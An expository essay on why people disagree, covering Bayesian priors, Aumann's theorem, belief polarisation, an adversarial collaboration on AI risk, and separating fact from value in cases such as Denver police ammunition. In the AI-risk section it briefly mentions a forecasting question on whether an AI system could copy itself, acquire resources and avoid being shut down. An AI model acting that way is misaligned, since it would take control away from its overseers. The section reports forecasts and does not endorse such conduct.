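The conflict experiments usually created disagreement by briefly training people on an artificial task. Leon Rappoport warned in 1969 that the research would remain "a laboratory analogue" unless differences acquired in ordinary life produced the same results. By 1976, Brehmer thought that many of the findings also held for real tasks, citing the Dow study and several projects that had helped communities form policies.

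The later studies give less support to Brehmer's most striking result, that people usually become less consistent as they try to agree. McCarthy (1977) paired people who already held different policies and gave them no correct answers. Their policies became more similar, they applied them more consistently, and their agreement rose. At first, agreement depended more on consistency than on how similar their policies were, which supports Brehmer's view that consistency is important.

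The task may explain the difference. Brehmer's participants had to discard a newly learned rule that no longer gave the right answers. McCarthy's participants had no new rule to discover, so they may have had less reason to experiment. If so, inconsistency should rise mainly when people are learning a changed task, such as when doctors start to use a new diagnostic test, and not necessarily when experienced people argue about a familiar one. But McCarthy's study also differed from the standard experiment in other ways, such as letting pairs choose whether to make a joint judgement, so it cannot establish that the task explains the difference.

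People can also have similar policies and still disagree about questions they care about. In 1977 Summers, Ashworth and Feldman-Summers compared participants' judgements of solutions to social problems. The participants had very similar policies but applied them less consistently, which limited how far their judgements agreed. The study shows false disagreement outside the usual trained tasks. It doesn't show how discussion would have affected that disagreement, because the researchers paired the answers at random and the participants never met.

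Dhami and Olsson criticise the move away from training participants, because researchers who use existing differences have less control over the conflict and may not know its source. This is a real drawback, but an experiment that trains everyone from the beginning cannot show what happens when a doctor has to reconsider a policy built up over twenty years. The doctor might abandon that policy more slowly than a participant abandons an hour's training, and so remain more consistent.

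### Why the research declined

Few researchers pursued these questions. Dhami and Olsson searched for journal articles that cited Hammond's 1965 paper or Brehmer's 1976 review, and found 126 published from 1977 to 2007. Only 17 used the lens model to study this kind of conflict, and no more than one appeared in any year from 1980 onwards. The search would have missed studies that cited neither paper, including some work on negotiation, but the decline is too steep for these omissions to explain fully.

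Members of the Brunswik Society, a small group of researchers working in Brunswik's tradition, discussed the reasons at a meeting in 2006. They recalled thinking that Hammond and Brehmer had already answered the most interesting questions, and being drawn to other subjects such as clinical judgement. The experiments also took a lot of time and many participants, and later students often lacked the statistical training for the lens model equation. These recollections come from people who stayed in the field, and those who left might have given other reasons.

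Interest in group conflict grew again in the 1990s, but researchers used different methods. In an influential 1995 study, Karen Jehn measured what she called *task conflict* by asking employees to answer questions on a five-point scale, such as how often people in their work unit disagreed about the work. A questionnaire like this is much easier to use in a real organisation than a series of repeated cases, and it can show whether teams that report more conflict perform better or worse. But a team whose members disagree about what matters could give the same answers as one whose members share a policy but apply it inconsistently.

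## Different background beliefs and mental models

Two people can define a question identically, read the same evidence and apply their own rules correctly, yet still disagree about what the evidence shows. They can rarely learn from the evidence itself how it came about, or how plausible the conclusion was before anyone collected it, so they have to rely on beliefs they already hold. Whether two fully rational people can disagree on identical evidence therefore depends on whether rational people can start with different beliefs.

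### One report, two conclusions

Suppose Ames and Boyd each think a new drug has a 50% chance of working. They then read the manufacturer's report of a successful trial. Ames thinks the probability of such a report is 0.9 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. Boyd agrees with the first figure but puts the second at 0.95, perhaps because Boyd thinks companies with failing drugs try hardest to find a flattering analysis.

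Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form it is

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The probability a person starts with is the *prior*. The two probabilities in brackets are the *likelihoods*, and dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*.

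| | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of this report if the drug works | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of this report if it does not | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Probability that the drug works, after reading | 82% | 49% |

Both doctors followed the rule correctly. The same prior, likelihoods and evidence always give the same answer, so two people who reach different answers from the same evidence must have different priors or likelihoods, unless one of them has made an error. Ames and Boyd have the same prior but different likelihoods. If Boyd had instead shared Ames's likelihoods but started with a prior of 10%, Boyd would have reached 33%.

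More reports from the company would not bring Ames and Boyd closer to agreement. After ten favourable reports, each independent of the others, Ames would be almost certain that the drug works, while Boyd's probability would have fallen to 37%. One successful trial by a hospital they both trust would bring them much closer. If both put the chance of a successful trial at 0.9 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't, Ames moves from 82% to 95% and Boyd from 49% to 81%.

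Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, in which the prior corresponds to the constant in a fitted policy and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio corresponds to a cue weight. A researcher who fitted a policy to many of Boyd's judgements would find that company trials had almost no weight, but could not tell from the equation why. Boyd might have overlooked the trials, or read every one and discounted it because of a mental model of how companies produce reports. That model is a claim about the world, and the doctors could test it by checking how often drugs that later failed had begun with a glowing company trial.

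### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people with different evidence cannot "agree to disagree". If they have the same prior, revise it by Bayes' rule, and have *common knowledge* of their current probabilities for some claim, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

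For example, suppose Ames and Boyd now share both the 50% prior and Ames's likelihoods, and each privately reads one of two independent trials. Ames's trial succeeded, which raises Ames's estimate to 82%, while Boyd's failed, which lowers Boyd's to 11%. If they tell each other only these two numbers, each can work out the result the other read and combine both trials to reach 36%. In more complicated cases, they may have to announce revised figures several times. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that knowing another person's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

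The common prior is the most demanding condition, because it has to cover everything the two people believed before they saw their evidence, including how often failing drugs get good reports. The original Ames and Boyd, who read the manufacturer's report differently, did not have a common prior, even though both started at 50%. Aumann's theorem therefore does not apply to them, and they can keep disagreeing even if they know each other's views perfectly.

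*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that, in practice, the obstacles that stop people from sharing data can also stop them from making their honest estimates common knowledge. Ames, for example, may suspect that Boyd is exaggerating or has misread the trial. Some theorists have treated the theorem as evidence against its assumption of common priors. The economist Stephen Morris wrote that perhaps the best argument against common priors is that they would make it impossible for apparently rational people to disagree in public.

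The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared figure is a good one. Suppose someone tosses two coins and shows one to Ames and the other to Boyd. Each gives a 50% chance that the coins match, and telling each other this figure reveals nothing about the coins. They agree, but if they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the coins matched.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

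Two people can read the same report and end up further apart than they began. Psychologists call this *belief polarisation*. In the best-known demonstration, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two invented studies, one indicating that it deters crime and one indicating that it does not. By the end, the supporters said they believed more strongly in deterrence and the opponents said they believed in it less. Ross and a colleague later wrote that this was contrary to "any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

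*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) reports that a single study usually moved both groups towards its finding, but moved each group more when the finding supported its existing view. However, supporters who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced of deterrence after reading the unfavourable one. This may have been chance, as the original report gave no measure of how much individuals varied.

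Lord, Ross and Lepper also had participants rate how far their own beliefs had changed, on a scale from −8 to +8, but such self-reports may be wrong. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues compared such reports with attitudes measured before and after reading, and the direct measurements showed little of the polarisation that people had reported.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Jern and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which people who did not drink coffee became more convinced that it caused a disease after reading two conflicting studies, while heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds. In 1995 McHoskey gave people arguments for and against the official account of President Kennedy's assassination, and only those with strong opinions moved further apart in their views. Taber and colleagues found the same pattern across eight political issues in 2009. In 1997 Munro and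 Ditto gave people conflicting studies about stereotypes of gay people. Participants' attitudes towards gay people diverged, but their beliefs about how gay people behave did not.

Large survey experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, one of them on the death penalty, later found that people moved in the direction of the evidence whichever side they had started on. Reading the same material therefore seems able to polarise people, but much less reliably than the fame of the 1979 study suggests.

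### When polarisation is rational

Even a perfect replication would not prove that people are irrational. Jern and colleagues explain why with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both see from the board that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. The board's likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that Smith is stronger is therefore above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

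They then consider two people who agree on all the likelihoods. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, both people must change their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. For the same reason, they cannot move towards each other from opposite sides, although people usually consider meeting in the middle reasonable. If the evidence also depends on some third fact, and the two people have different priors about that fact, they can rationally move in opposite directions.

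They apply this to the death penalty in one of their models. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob's figures are the reverse, so each expects most experts to disagree with them. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth when the experts are right, but only a 50% chance when they are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

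Alice and Bob now read one study on each side. If the experts are right, the chance of getting these two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The conflicting results therefore make it more likely that the experts are wrong, which Alice and Bob each take as support for their own view. By Bayes' rule, Alice goes from 80% to 88% and Bob from 20% to 12%.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that the people in the 1979 experiment thought this way, and it would be surprising if supporters and opponents had both expected the experts to be against them. But a second model makes no assumption about experts. In it, people dismiss a study as noise if its result is far from what they expect, and this also produces polarisation. The probabilities in such models do not have to be very carefully chosen. When the researchers set them at random, between 5% and 12% of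 the models with a suitable structure produced polarisation.

The third fact is often easier to investigate than the main dispute. Ames and Boyd might agree about how honest and dishonest companies report their trials, and differ only about which kind of company made this drug. If so, they would learn more from the company's record than from another of its reports. In a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power both became more confident after reading about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected even a safe plant to have breakdowns that its safeguards would contain, while opponents may have thought a safe plant would have no breakdowns. The two groups might learn more from discussing how plants fail than from reading about another accident.

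### The rival explanation: motivated reasoning

Many psychologists think people polarise because they want their side to be right. In *motivated reasoning*, a person accepts welcome evidence at face value and looks for flaws in the rest. *Polarization and disagreement*, from the Munich research centre CAS LMU, distinguishes motivated reasoning from biased interpretation, in which a person's background beliefs influence how they read new evidence too much, whether or not they want a particular answer.

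The participants in the 1979 experiment rated the study that supported their own view as more convincing. This is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because someone with good reason to believe that a drug works should suspect a flaw in a trial that found no effect, just as a cook who sees a thermometer read 40°C in boiling water should suspect the thermometer. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask people, before they see any results, how likely each result would be if the drug worked and if it didn't. If Boyd says beforehand that 95% of drugs that don't work get good reports, Boyd's later scepticism about a good report follows from that belief. If Boyd says 20% and raises the figure only after reading an unwelcome report, motivated reasoning becomes more plausible.

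Researchers can also change the motive and keep the information fixed. For *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues first repeated an experiment that Jern and his co-authors had designed to make polarisation rational. In the repeat, 314 Americans were asked to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases. The diseases were of two types, with two diseases in each. A graph showed how common each disease was, and one type was more common overall. The participants then saw two test results, each 70% likely to be correct, that pointed to different types.

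Under Bayes' rule, one pair of results should raise someone's confidence in the type that was more common from 65% to 83%, and lower the confidence of someone who has seen the opposite graph from 35% to 17%. About 45% of the participants who saw this pair became more confident in their original view, compared with about 31% of a control group whose results favoured neither type. But the average confidence of those who saw the pair rose hardly any more than the control group's, so people polarised less than they rationally should have. The findings best fitted a model in which people keep only two possibilities in mind at a time.

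A second experiment, with 1,206 people, added a financial motive. Participants had to work out the cause of a problem in their home state, such as acid in a lake. For half of them, fixing one of the possible causes would raise their taxes by 5%. These people said the issue affected them more than the other half did, but Gelpí and colleagues found no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. Models that included motivated reasoning also fitted the data worse than those without it.

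The experiment is a fair test of whether a small financial motive distorts how people read a test result, but not of what happens when someone has defended a belief for years or has friends who would disapprove of a change of mind. In an unplanned analysis, liberals and moderates were also more inclined from the start to blame human activity for the acid, whichever cause the graph had made more likely. Loyalties may therefore affect people's prior beliefs more than their reactions to evidence, although the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

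Studies of conspiracy beliefs give some indirect evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which people talked with an AI system that offered evidence tailored to their reasons, and these conversations substantially and lastingly weakened their conspiracy beliefs. Psychologists have often explained such beliefs by a wish to believe, but that explanation would predict that facts have little effect. At least part of what sustained these beliefs must have been something that evidence could change.

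### Whether people can see the change coming

Another test is whether people can predict which way their own beliefs will move on average. Ames sees a 55% chance of a favourable company report, which would raise Ames's probability to 82%, and a 45% chance of an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 11%. Weighted by their chances, these results average 50%, which is where Ames started. Boyd's figures also average 50%, although under Boyd's likelihoods an unfavourable report would raise the probability to 67%. Beliefs revised by Bayes' rule always average out to the starting probability, which statisticians call the *martingale property*. If Ames knew that reading the report would on average increase Ames's confidence, Ames ought to be more confident already.

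The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real polarisation often breaks this rule. People sort themselves into like-minded groups, and someone about to join one can often predict which way their opinions will drift. Different background beliefs cannot explain this within standard Bayesian theory, because the rule applies whatever the person's prior. The 1979 experiment does not test this point, because participants did not know in advance what they would read.

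However, a predictable change in belief does not prove motivated reasoning. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts most of psychologists' findings about the causes of predictable polarisation but denies that it has to be irrational. To allow for this, he drops some standard Bayesian assumptions. Researchers could also fit competing models to the same people's judgements. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) does this for polarisation about climate change, using Bayesian networks to help identify the beliefs that drive it.

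### Whether evidence allows only one rational conclusion

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start with, so it leaves open whether Ames or Boyd is wrong. Some philosophers accept *uniqueness*, the view that a person's total evidence allows exactly one rational attitude to any claim. Others accept *permissivism*, the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one.

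Roger White defended uniqueness in his 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness". Suppose the evidence allowed Ames to believe either that the drug works or that it does not, and Ames knew this. Ames could form a belief by studying the evidence or by swallowing a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, the evidence would allow the resulting belief. White saw no reason for Ames to expect careful study to be more likely than the pill to lead to the truth, in which case there would be little point in weighing the evidence. He also argued that evidence cannot support both a claim and its opposite. If Ames thinks the evidence shows that the drug works, Ames should think that anyone who concludes the opposite from it has misjudged it.

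Miriam Schoenfield answered the pill argument in "Permission to Believe" (2014). She argues that people use *epistemic standards* to get from a body of evidence to a belief, and that more than one set of standards can be rational. Each person regards their own set as the best guide to the truth. Ames therefore has a reason to study the evidence instead of taking the pill, because by Ames's own standards, studying it is more likely to lead to a true belief, and the pill might instil the conclusion that those standards reject. Ames can admit that Boyd is rational without thinking that Boyd's standards are equally likely to lead to the truth.

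She used this to explain what people should do when they learn that their upbringing shaped their beliefs. If Ames discovers that a different medical school would have taught different standards, that alone is no reason to drop a belief, but evidence that Ames had misapplied Ames's own standards, for instance because of tiredness, would be a reason to drop it.

Schoenfield's reply shows that a permissivist need not treat belief as arbitrary, but it does little to resolve the dispute between the doctors, because both can defend their standards in the same way. Those who believe in uniqueness have their own difficulty, since they need a principle that picks out the single correct prior. The obvious candidate, giving every possibility an equal chance, produces different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Uniqueness is also harder to believe about exact numbers than about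 plain belief and disbelief. Few people would call Ames irrational for saying 82% when the evidence supposedly required 80%.

The two sides of this debate would agree about most practical disputes, because "the same evidence" usually means the same file. Uniqueness concerns total evidence, which includes everything a person learned before opening the file. If Boyd once worked for a drug company and Ames did not, they have different total evidence about company reports, so both may be rational even if White is right. They can tell each other what they have seen, but years of experience are hard to convey in a conversation.

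### The AI-risk collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether shared reading and long discussion can resolve a deep disagreement. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median *superforecaster*, a generalist with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for concern about AI.

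The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

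The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics first read essays arguing for concern. The two groups then argued in an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that might shift their views on the risk by 2100. All the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising.

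| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100: first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100: final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
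| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, and discussion may not have caused even the small movement between them. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. The AI model GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because of how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

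Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, members of each group listed the best arguments for the other side, and their lists closely matched the other side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that deeply understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it, and some participants still felt that the other group had misread them.

In their forecasts, both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and they gave fairly similar odds that it would do severe harm within a thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would overtake people in every relevant respect, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that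 long theoretical arguments often turn out wrong, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

Participants' mental models also differed within the groups. Ten of the 22 said a year of 15% growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Like Alice and Bob at the chessboard, some participants would take the same event as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others would take it as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

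No single crux would resolve much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later (the martingale property). A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since that possibility alone would bring the average to 0.1%. Participants may also have read the crux questions differently, with the sceptics imagining a harmless technicality where the others imagined an AI defying a government.

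The participants knew one another's forecasts and had weeks to explain them. If they had also shared a common prior and trusted each other to reason well, Aumann's theorem would have led us to expect much more agreement, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The groups' different starting points suggest that they lacked a common prior, but Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that motives unconnected with the truth may have played a part. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may be because people defer to their friends, or because they reasonably assume that friends who changed their minds had learned something new.

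The study is small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly and already had settled views, so it cannot show how often discussion resolves ordinary disagreements. It also had no comparison group that waited two months without discussion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, suggests that beliefs can change more than they did in this study. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. However, those scholars could often run a new experiment together, and nobody can run an experiment to settle a question about the year 2100.

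A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. The answers to 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risk. The short-term results therefore don't yet give either group a reason to defer to the other.

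## Mixing questions of fact with questions of value

Even if the two groups in the AI-risk project had agreed on one figure for the danger, they could still have disagreed about how much the world should give up to reduce it. Dhami and Mumpower describe how Leonard Adelman, who worked with Hammond on public policy, divided the judgements behind a policy into three types. *Factual judgements* are about what is or will be, *value judgements* are about what ought to be, and *evaluative judgements* combine the two to reach a decision.

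The claim that the arthritis painkiller causes 9 extra stomach bleeds per 1,000 patients is a factual judgement. The claim that avoiding one bleed matters more than relieving 50 people's pain is a value judgement. The conclusion that doctors should stop prescribing the drug is an evaluative judgement, and someone could reject it by rejecting either of the other two. People who agree on values still need facts to decide what to do. In an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas (2009), everyone may want to reduce the health effects of air pollution, but no policy will work unless someone knows which pollutants are dangerous.

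Many ordinary words combine a factual claim with a value judgement. In *Expert Disagreement* (2017), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman cites a survey in which 88% of American scientists, but only 37% of the public, considered genetically modified food safe to eat. Calling a food safe means estimating the chance that it will hurt someone and judging that chance acceptable. The public may have thought harm more likely than the scientists did, or may have insisted on a lower chance of harm, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation.

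Sandman also noticed that experts' factual beliefs tend to match their values. In 2017, when Republicans proposed a replacement for Obamacare, the US health-insurance law, the experts who worried most about poor people losing coverage thought the other side was exaggerating the savings. The experts who most wanted the savings expected far fewer people to lose coverage. A large reform could easily save a lot of money and also cause many people to lose coverage, yet he found few experts who expected both.

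Sandman suspects that what experts want influences what they believe. The influence could also run the other way, since anyone who expects few people to lose coverage under a bill has a good reason to support it. He relies largely on his own experience as a consultant, so he cannot establish how common the pattern is. But the possibility is a good reason to ask for factual and value judgements separately, because someone asked only "Is this a good bill?" can let one influence the other without anyone noticing.

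### The Denver bullet dispute

Hammond and Adelman tried to separate questions of fact from questions of value in a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, Colorado, and published the results in 1976. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought did too little to stop a wounded person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, saying that it flattened on impact and so was more likely to stop the person and less likely to pass through or ricochet.

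The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups were among those who objected to new hollow-pointed bullets for the Denver police. Opponents said the bullets were dum-dums, an outlawed type, and caused worse injuries than the old ones. A proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974, Denver Public Library), would have banned the police from using them.

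At public hearings, the two sides argued about which bullet was better, and both called on ballistics experts. Hammond and Adelman thought that officials and experts had swapped roles. Officials were making claims about how bullets behave that they were not qualified to make. Ballistics experts who recommended a bullet were in effect deciding how much injury to a suspect was acceptable to protect a police officer, which their training did not qualify them to do. Someone who called the hollow-point "better" might have meant that it stopped people more reliably, or that stopping them mattered more than the injuries it caused.

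Researchers could study the bullets' effects. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* explains that in September 1973 a federal laboratory had hired the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories to do so. But no measurement could settle how Denver should weigh a suspect's injuries against an officer's safety.

Hammond and Adelman therefore gave each group a different task. The officials identified three consequences of the choice that mattered: how well a bullet stops a person from returning fire, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each one. The experts did not decide how much each consequence should count, because that was a question of values.

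Finally, Hammond and Adelman combined each bullet's ratings into a weighted sum, giving the three dimensions equal weights. The invented ratings below illustrate this. They run from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a high rating for injury means that serious injury is unlikely.

| Bullet | Stopping | Avoiding serious injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% of the weight on stopping |
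|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 34 |
| P | 90 | 20 | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Q wins with equal weights. P wins if the officials put 80% of the weight on stopping and 10% on each of the other two dimensions, even though the experts' ratings are the same. If the other two dimensions split the remaining weight equally, P overtakes Q when stopping has about 54% of the weight. Officials who disagree about whether stopping deserves 30% or 40% therefore don't need to settle this, because Q wins either way. Q also beats the old bullet under any weights because it is better on every dimension.

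Hammond and Adelman recommended a different bullet. They wrote that it had "greater stopping effectiveness" and was "less apt to cause injury" than the standard bullet. It was also less of a threat to bystanders. The police department and the city council both accepted it, and the police put it into use.

Denver was fortunate that it could improve on its old bullet without settling how much each concern should count. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the method can resolve conflicts where every option is worse than another on some dimension. Officials choosing between P and Q would still have had to argue about the weights. The council's acceptance also does not show that the new bullet injured fewer people.

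Equal weights are not neutral when two dimensions measure nearly the same thing. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were "almost perfectly confounded", so a bullet's rating on one nearly determined its rating on the other. If the two ratings rose and fell together, two-thirds of the weight went to almost a single property of the bullets. Whoever draws up the list of dimensions can give a concern more influence by including it twice under different names, so people need to examine the list as well as the weights.

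### Opposite decisions from the same probability

The effect of values is easier to calculate for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose Ames and Boyd agree that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and they must decide now whether to treat it. Treating a healthy patient has a cost, such as side effects, and so does leaving a sick patient untreated. Treatment is the better choice on average when

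chance of disease × cost of missed disease > chance of no disease × cost of needless treatment.

Rearranging this gives the *decision threshold*, the chance of disease above which a doctor should treat:

threshold = cost of needless treatment ÷ (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed disease).

Ames thinks missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Boyd thinks the two mistakes are equally bad.

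| | Ames | Boyd |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of needless treatment | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of missed disease | 9 | 1 |
| Threshold | 10% | 50% |
| Average cost of treating this patient | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Average cost of not treating | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Decision | Treat | Do not treat |

More evidence that the chance is 20% would not bring the doctors closer to agreement. They need to discuss how bad each mistake is, and some of that discussion will be factual. If Boyd thinks the disease usually clears up without treatment, medical records could show whether that is true. The figures of 9 and 1 reflect a pure difference in values only once the doctors agree about what happens to patients in each case. They might then decide to use the patient's judgement of how bad each mistake is instead of their own.

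A decision alone does not show the judgements of fact and value behind it. Suppose a third doctor puts the chance of disease at 60% and has the same threshold as Boyd. This doctor will treat the patient, as Ames does, but disagrees with Ames about both the probability of disease and the harms of a wrong decision. The oncologists who recommended chemotherapy most and least often may have estimated each patient's risk similarly but had different thresholds. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them about the risks and the harms separately.

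### False positives and false negatives

In a 1996 book on social policy, Hammond argued that uncertainty can seldom be eliminated, so errors are inevitable and some people will be treated unjustly. Anyone who makes many yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty will make some *false positives*, such as treating a healthy patient or paying an invalid welfare claim, and some *false negatives*, such as missing a disease or rejecting a valid claim. With the same information, moving the threshold for saying yes reduces one kind of error only by risking more of the other. The two kinds also harm different people, since a strict welfare office fails people who need help and a lenient one wastes taxpayers' money.

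Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups: 600 with a 5% chance of disease, 300 with a 20% chance and 100 with a 70% chance. Altogether, 160 of them have the disease. Ames treats everyone in the 20% and 70% groups, while Boyd treats only the 70% group.

| | Healthy patients treated | Sick patients missed | Total cost by Ames's values | Total cost by Boyd's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames's threshold (10%) | 270 | 30 | 540 | 300 |
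| Boyd's threshold (50%) | 30 | 90 | 840 | 120 |

Each doctor's threshold gives the lower total by that doctor's own values, so neither can show from these figures that the other has made a mistake.

Better information can still end the dispute in practice. Suppose a new test divides the 300 patients in the 20% group into 60 with an 80% chance of disease and 240 with a 5% chance. No patient's chance of disease now falls between the two doctors' thresholds, so Ames and Boyd treat the same 160 patients, even though their values differ as much as before. They treat 42 healthy people and miss 42 sick ones, which reduces the total harm to 420 by Ames's values and 84 by Boyd's. Something similar may have happened when the genomic test brought the oncologists closer together.

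Uncertainty cannot always be reduced in this way. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued that methods for coping with uncertainty are just as necessary as methods for reducing it, and that people overlook them when they apply science to social policy. In 1996 Hammond recommended one such method, *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart from where the judge sets the threshold between them. The new test improves the doctors' ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, but the doctors' values determine the threshold.

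### The argument from inductive risk

In both Denver and the treatment example, the facts and the values come from separate sets of judgements. This separation relies on the long-standing assumption that experts can establish the facts without using values of their own. *Perils of Value Neutrality* (Thacher, 2014) quotes the sociologist Max Weber's warning that "a full understanding of the facts ceases" once researchers introduce their personal value judgements.

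The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements, because their work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would require stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

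Rudner thought that earlier arguments for the same conclusion were too weak. Scientists' values influence what they study, but one can reply that they choose a topic before the research begins. Scientists also have personal biases, but one can reply that a good scientist tries to suppress them. Neither reply answers the argument from inductive risk, because nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis without deciding how much evidence is enough. In statistics, this standard is the significance level. Researchers who use the common 5% level accept that when there is no real effect, they will still report one about 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a textbook's concession that there was "nothing sacred" about such levels.

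Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example, which she retells in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a study of the toxic chemical dioxin, completed in 1978. Researchers gave rats one of three doses for two years, kept another group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

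Pathologists who call too many doubtful slides cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless regulation, while calling too few cancerous will make it look safer and may leave people unprotected. A re-evaluation sponsored by industry helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

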